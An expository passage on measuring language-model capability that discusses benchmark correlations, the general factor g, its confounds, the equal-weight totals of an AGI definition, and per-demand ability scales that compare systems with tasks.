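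Jordanous (2012), in *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, analysed the words that researchers associate with creativity and grouped them into 14 components. The evaluator says what creativity involves in a particular field, chooses standards to test it by, and tests each system against them. To compare three programs that improvise music, Jordanous had judges rate them on the components, then weighted the ratings by each component's importance in improvisation. This produces a ranking, but readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own to the ratings. Jordanous also compared five systems that make different things, such as collages, poems and soundtracks. Shared weights would be harder to defend there, because a component that matters a lot for a poem may not matter much for a collage.

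Profiles have a cost, which is that they put hardly anyone in order. If scores on different dimensions are unrelated, the chance that one of two programs beats the other on all $k$ dimensions is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

If two systems are equally likely to lead on each dimension, independently of the others, the chance that one of them leads on every dimension is a half for two dimensions and 1 in 2,048 for twelve. The choice of dimensions can also reintroduce weights unnoticed. If a tester splits planning into short-term and long-term planning, planning counts twice, and Y may beat X on two dimensions out of three instead of one out of two.

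### The case for a general factor

So far conversation and planning have counted as separate abilities, but their scores could instead be imperfect measures of one ability. X and Y would then have a true order, and measurement error would explain why the two scores rank them differently.

The evidence for this view is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor, now called *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives the usual estimate that one component accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in people's scores. He also cites a finding that the general factors from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. The second figure is better support for a single scale, because if very different tests put people in nearly the same order, the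 choice of tests and weights doesn't matter much.

Factor analysis, the usual method, looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between many scores. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the one weighted sum that captures as much of the variance as possible. If $k$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, that sum captures a share of

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

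In the example, conversation and planning correlate at only 0.05, so the first principal component's share of the variance is 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for two unrelated tests. Twelve tests that all correlate with one another at 0.79 would give 81 per cent.

Language models' scores look much more like the second case. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, on twelve benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average of 0.79, and the first component explained 79 per cent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that explained 75 per cent, but it used the same leaderboard as Zhu, so the two results are hardly independent. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*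 (2026) found one factor that explained almost 70 per cent, though two more were distinguishable from noise. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, also found a dominant factor in 19 tasks from one collection of hard problems.

| Study | Data | Share of the first factor | Share after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% of all variance | – |
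| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% of all variance | 77% without the trend over time |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share | 59.6% without the effect of release date |
| Kearns | 19 tasks | 72% of the variance that the tasks share | 41% with the scores on a different scale |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because shared variance leaves out whatever is peculiar to each test.

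Zhu also tried a more practical check, predicting models' scores on one benchmark from their scores on the rest. For four benchmarks of paid professional work and similar tasks, a simple average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variance, and a version with three factors explained 81 per cent. That advantage disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees. For many purposes, then, a single average is nearly as useful as three factors.

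Strong correlation between benchmarks can still leave most pairs of models unordered. Suppose that scores follow bell curves and that each pair of the twelve benchmarks correlates at 0.8. If we pick two models at random, one will beat the other on all twelve benchmarks only about 43 per cent of the time. That is far more often than the 1 in 2,048 expected if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, but in more than half of all pairs, as with X and Y, each model still beats the other on some benchmarks, though measurement error may explain some of these cases.

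The ADeLe Team, whose own method starts from a fixed list of abilities, finds it inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and also that their abilities are "jagged", or very uneven. Given these figures, both can be true.

### What else could make the scores rise together

The correlations could come from a general ability, or from differences in the models' age and size. In a school with pupils from five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the effect of release date cut the factor's share by about 15 points, but the confidence interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33, so the share may not have dropped. Kearns found that controlling for model size lowered the average correlation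 between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

A single scale can still rank old models against new ones, since newer models are better at most things, and Zhu does not treat that progress as noise. But the scale works best for comparisons that hardly anyone needs, such as a 2023 model against a 2026 one. Buyers usually choose between models from the same few months, and the shared trend doesn't help them choose.

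Shared training data may also explain why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that companies improve their models with known benchmarks in mind. A company that works on ten benchmarks at once will raise all ten scores, whether or not any general ability has improved.

The format of the tests may also contribute. If most benchmarks consist of short written questions with answers that a computer can check, a model that has learned to follow instructions and answer in the right form gains on all of them. A statistical model called the bifactor model can help separate such effects. As *AI Cartography* (2026) explains, it attributes every answer to a general factor and a second factor specific to one benchmark, and assumes that the two are uncorrelated. To isolate the effects of format,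 a tester would define the second factor by format instead of by benchmark. Even then, the effect of a format that every benchmark shared would be indistinguishable from general ability.

The size of the factor also depends on how the scores are spaced, which ordinal scales leave undefined. Kearns replaced percentages with their log-odds, as in the Rasch model, which stretches both ends of the scale. A rise from 90 to 99 per cent becomes 2.4, and a rise from 50 to 59 only 0.36. The change keeps the models in the same order on every task, but one dominant factor, with 72 per cent of the shared variance, became two of nearly equal size, with 41 and 37 per cent. When Zhu made the same change to the leaderboard scores, the first factor's share rose from 74.5 to 91.8 per cent. A claim about how many abilities there are therefore needs a justification for the spacing of the scores.

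Finally, factor analysis detects only the abilities on which the tested models differ. If X, Y and Z all scored 5 for planning, the analysis would miss planning. The ADeLe Team argues that human abilities have a stable structure, while the population of AI systems changes every few months. They cite analyses that found three, one and two factors. The number of factors also depends on the rule used to count them. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) finds eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using a more permissive rule than Zhu's.

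Krakauer believes that the general factor in AI is already weakening. It explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 on. But four models are too few to show a trend. They can differ from one another in at most three independent ways, so one component has to explain at least a third of the variance even if there is no general factor.

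He also reports that once he removes the general component, seven of the ten correlations between his five benchmarks turn negative, and he takes this as a sign of underlying specialisation. But removing the component produces most of this pattern by itself. The five benchmarks count almost equally in the general component, so what is left of each model's scores has to add up to about zero. That makes the average remaining correlation about −0.25, and he found −0.24. His better evidence is that the two hardest benchmarks, in mathematics and science, still correlate at 0.59 after the removal, though this comes from only 19 models.

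None of these explanations excludes a general ability, and several could be true together. Krakauer separates *g* as a summary of scores from *g* as a cause of them, and the correlations establish it only as a summary. *From Benchmarks to Skills* is similarly cautious, and calls the comparison between language models and human test-takers mathematical rather than cognitive. A summary can give a rough forecast of how a model will do on the next benchmark, but it doesn't show that X's 8 and Y's 5 are imperfect measurements of the same thing.

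### A percentage of general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives both a profile of ability scores and a total. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its mental abilities. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on a century of factor analyses, and scores each out of 10 points.

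| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every line, so their order holds whatever the weights. The totals, however, assume that all ten abilities matter equally and that points for one make up for missing points in another. They also depend on smaller decisions, such as giving speech recognition four points and musical judgement one. GPT-5's total of 57 means that it has come 57 per cent of the way only if every point is an equal step.

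The hardest of these assumptions to accept is that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest components limit its power. Taken literally, the comparison would make a model's overall score equal to its lowest ability score, and both models would get 0 because neither can store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system scoring 90 overall but 0 for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the score for each ability along with the total.

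*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits definitions of AGI, credits the test with a precise reference and a theory that was not devised to judge AI, but notes that the tests and weights were discretionary choices made later. These choices affect the result. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues think that working memory and processing speed are not very informative about AI systems. Without those two components, GPT-4 would score 27.5 per cent and GPT-5 would score 62.5 per cent.

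The reference point is also unusual for a test based on human ability. A score of 100 describes someone who has mastered all ten areas, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they don't mean a typical person with a degree. Most graduates would presumably score lower. Unlike in an imitation game, a machine can't lose points for being better than people.

### Eighteen scales and no total

Zhou and colleagues rate questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences, or understanding what other people believe, without adding the ratings up. They wrote a rubric for each demand, with levels from 0 to "5 or above" and example questions for every level. The language model GPT-4o used the rubrics to label 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

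To find a model's ability on one scale, they do the following:

1. Keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one they want to measure.
2. Work out how often the model succeeds at each level of that demand.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates.
4. Take the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

Llama 3.1 405B gets 4.3 for natural sciences this way. It answered 62 per cent of the underlying questions correctly. If the 699 hardest questions were each repeated 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40 per cent, but its ability would still be 4.3. The figure also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike an average rank, an Elo rating or a general factor.

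Zhou and colleagues say these abilities lie on a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a true zero, like length. On such a scale, a model at 4 has twice the ability of a model at 2. This claim is stronger than their evidence for the levels. GPT-4o's labels agreed well with those of five people (average rank correlation 0.86), but a rank correlation compares only the order of the labels.

The scales also predict success on individual questions. The researchers trained a program to predict, from the levels alone, whether a given model would get a question right. It gave a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong about 84 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The figure was 81 per cent for kinds of task that weren't in its training data, and 75 for whole benchmarks that weren't. The program was a random forest, a set of decision trees that use only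 whether a level is above or below some cut-off, so it would have predicted just as well if the researchers had called level 5 level 50. The predictions therefore support the order of the levels but don't test their spacing.

The 4.3, by contrast, does depend on how the levels are spaced. If the levels were numbered differently, we could conclude only that Llama's halfway point lies between the levels now numbered 4 and 5. Few questions in the collection are hard enough that the strongest models fail half the time, so the researchers add an imaginary point at level 20, where they assume success is zero, and give it half of the total weight when they fit the curve. An ability above 5 therefore depends partly on an assumption about questions that nobody has written.

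Excluding questions on which another demand is higher also assumes that level 4 on one scale is comparable with level 4 on another. This is a weaker assumption than a sum requires, because it doesn't need an exchange rate between the scales.

Eighteen scales may be more than necessary. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their dimensions predicted almost as well as the full set, which fits the evidence that abilities overlap. The ADeLe Team, writing about the version of the study that Nature published in 2026, say the initial choice of abilities isn't very important as long as researchers check how well the chosen abilities predict.

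The method's most useful feature is that it compares a system with a task instead of with another system. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low and high scores elsewhere don't make up for it. If the scores of X, Y and Z are treated as abilities of this kind, a task that demands 7 for conversation and 2 for planning suits X but not Y, and one that demands 4 for each suits Y but not X. Z is likely to fail both. Which of X and Y ranks higher then depends on how many tasks of each sort there are, which the people who set the tasks can count.
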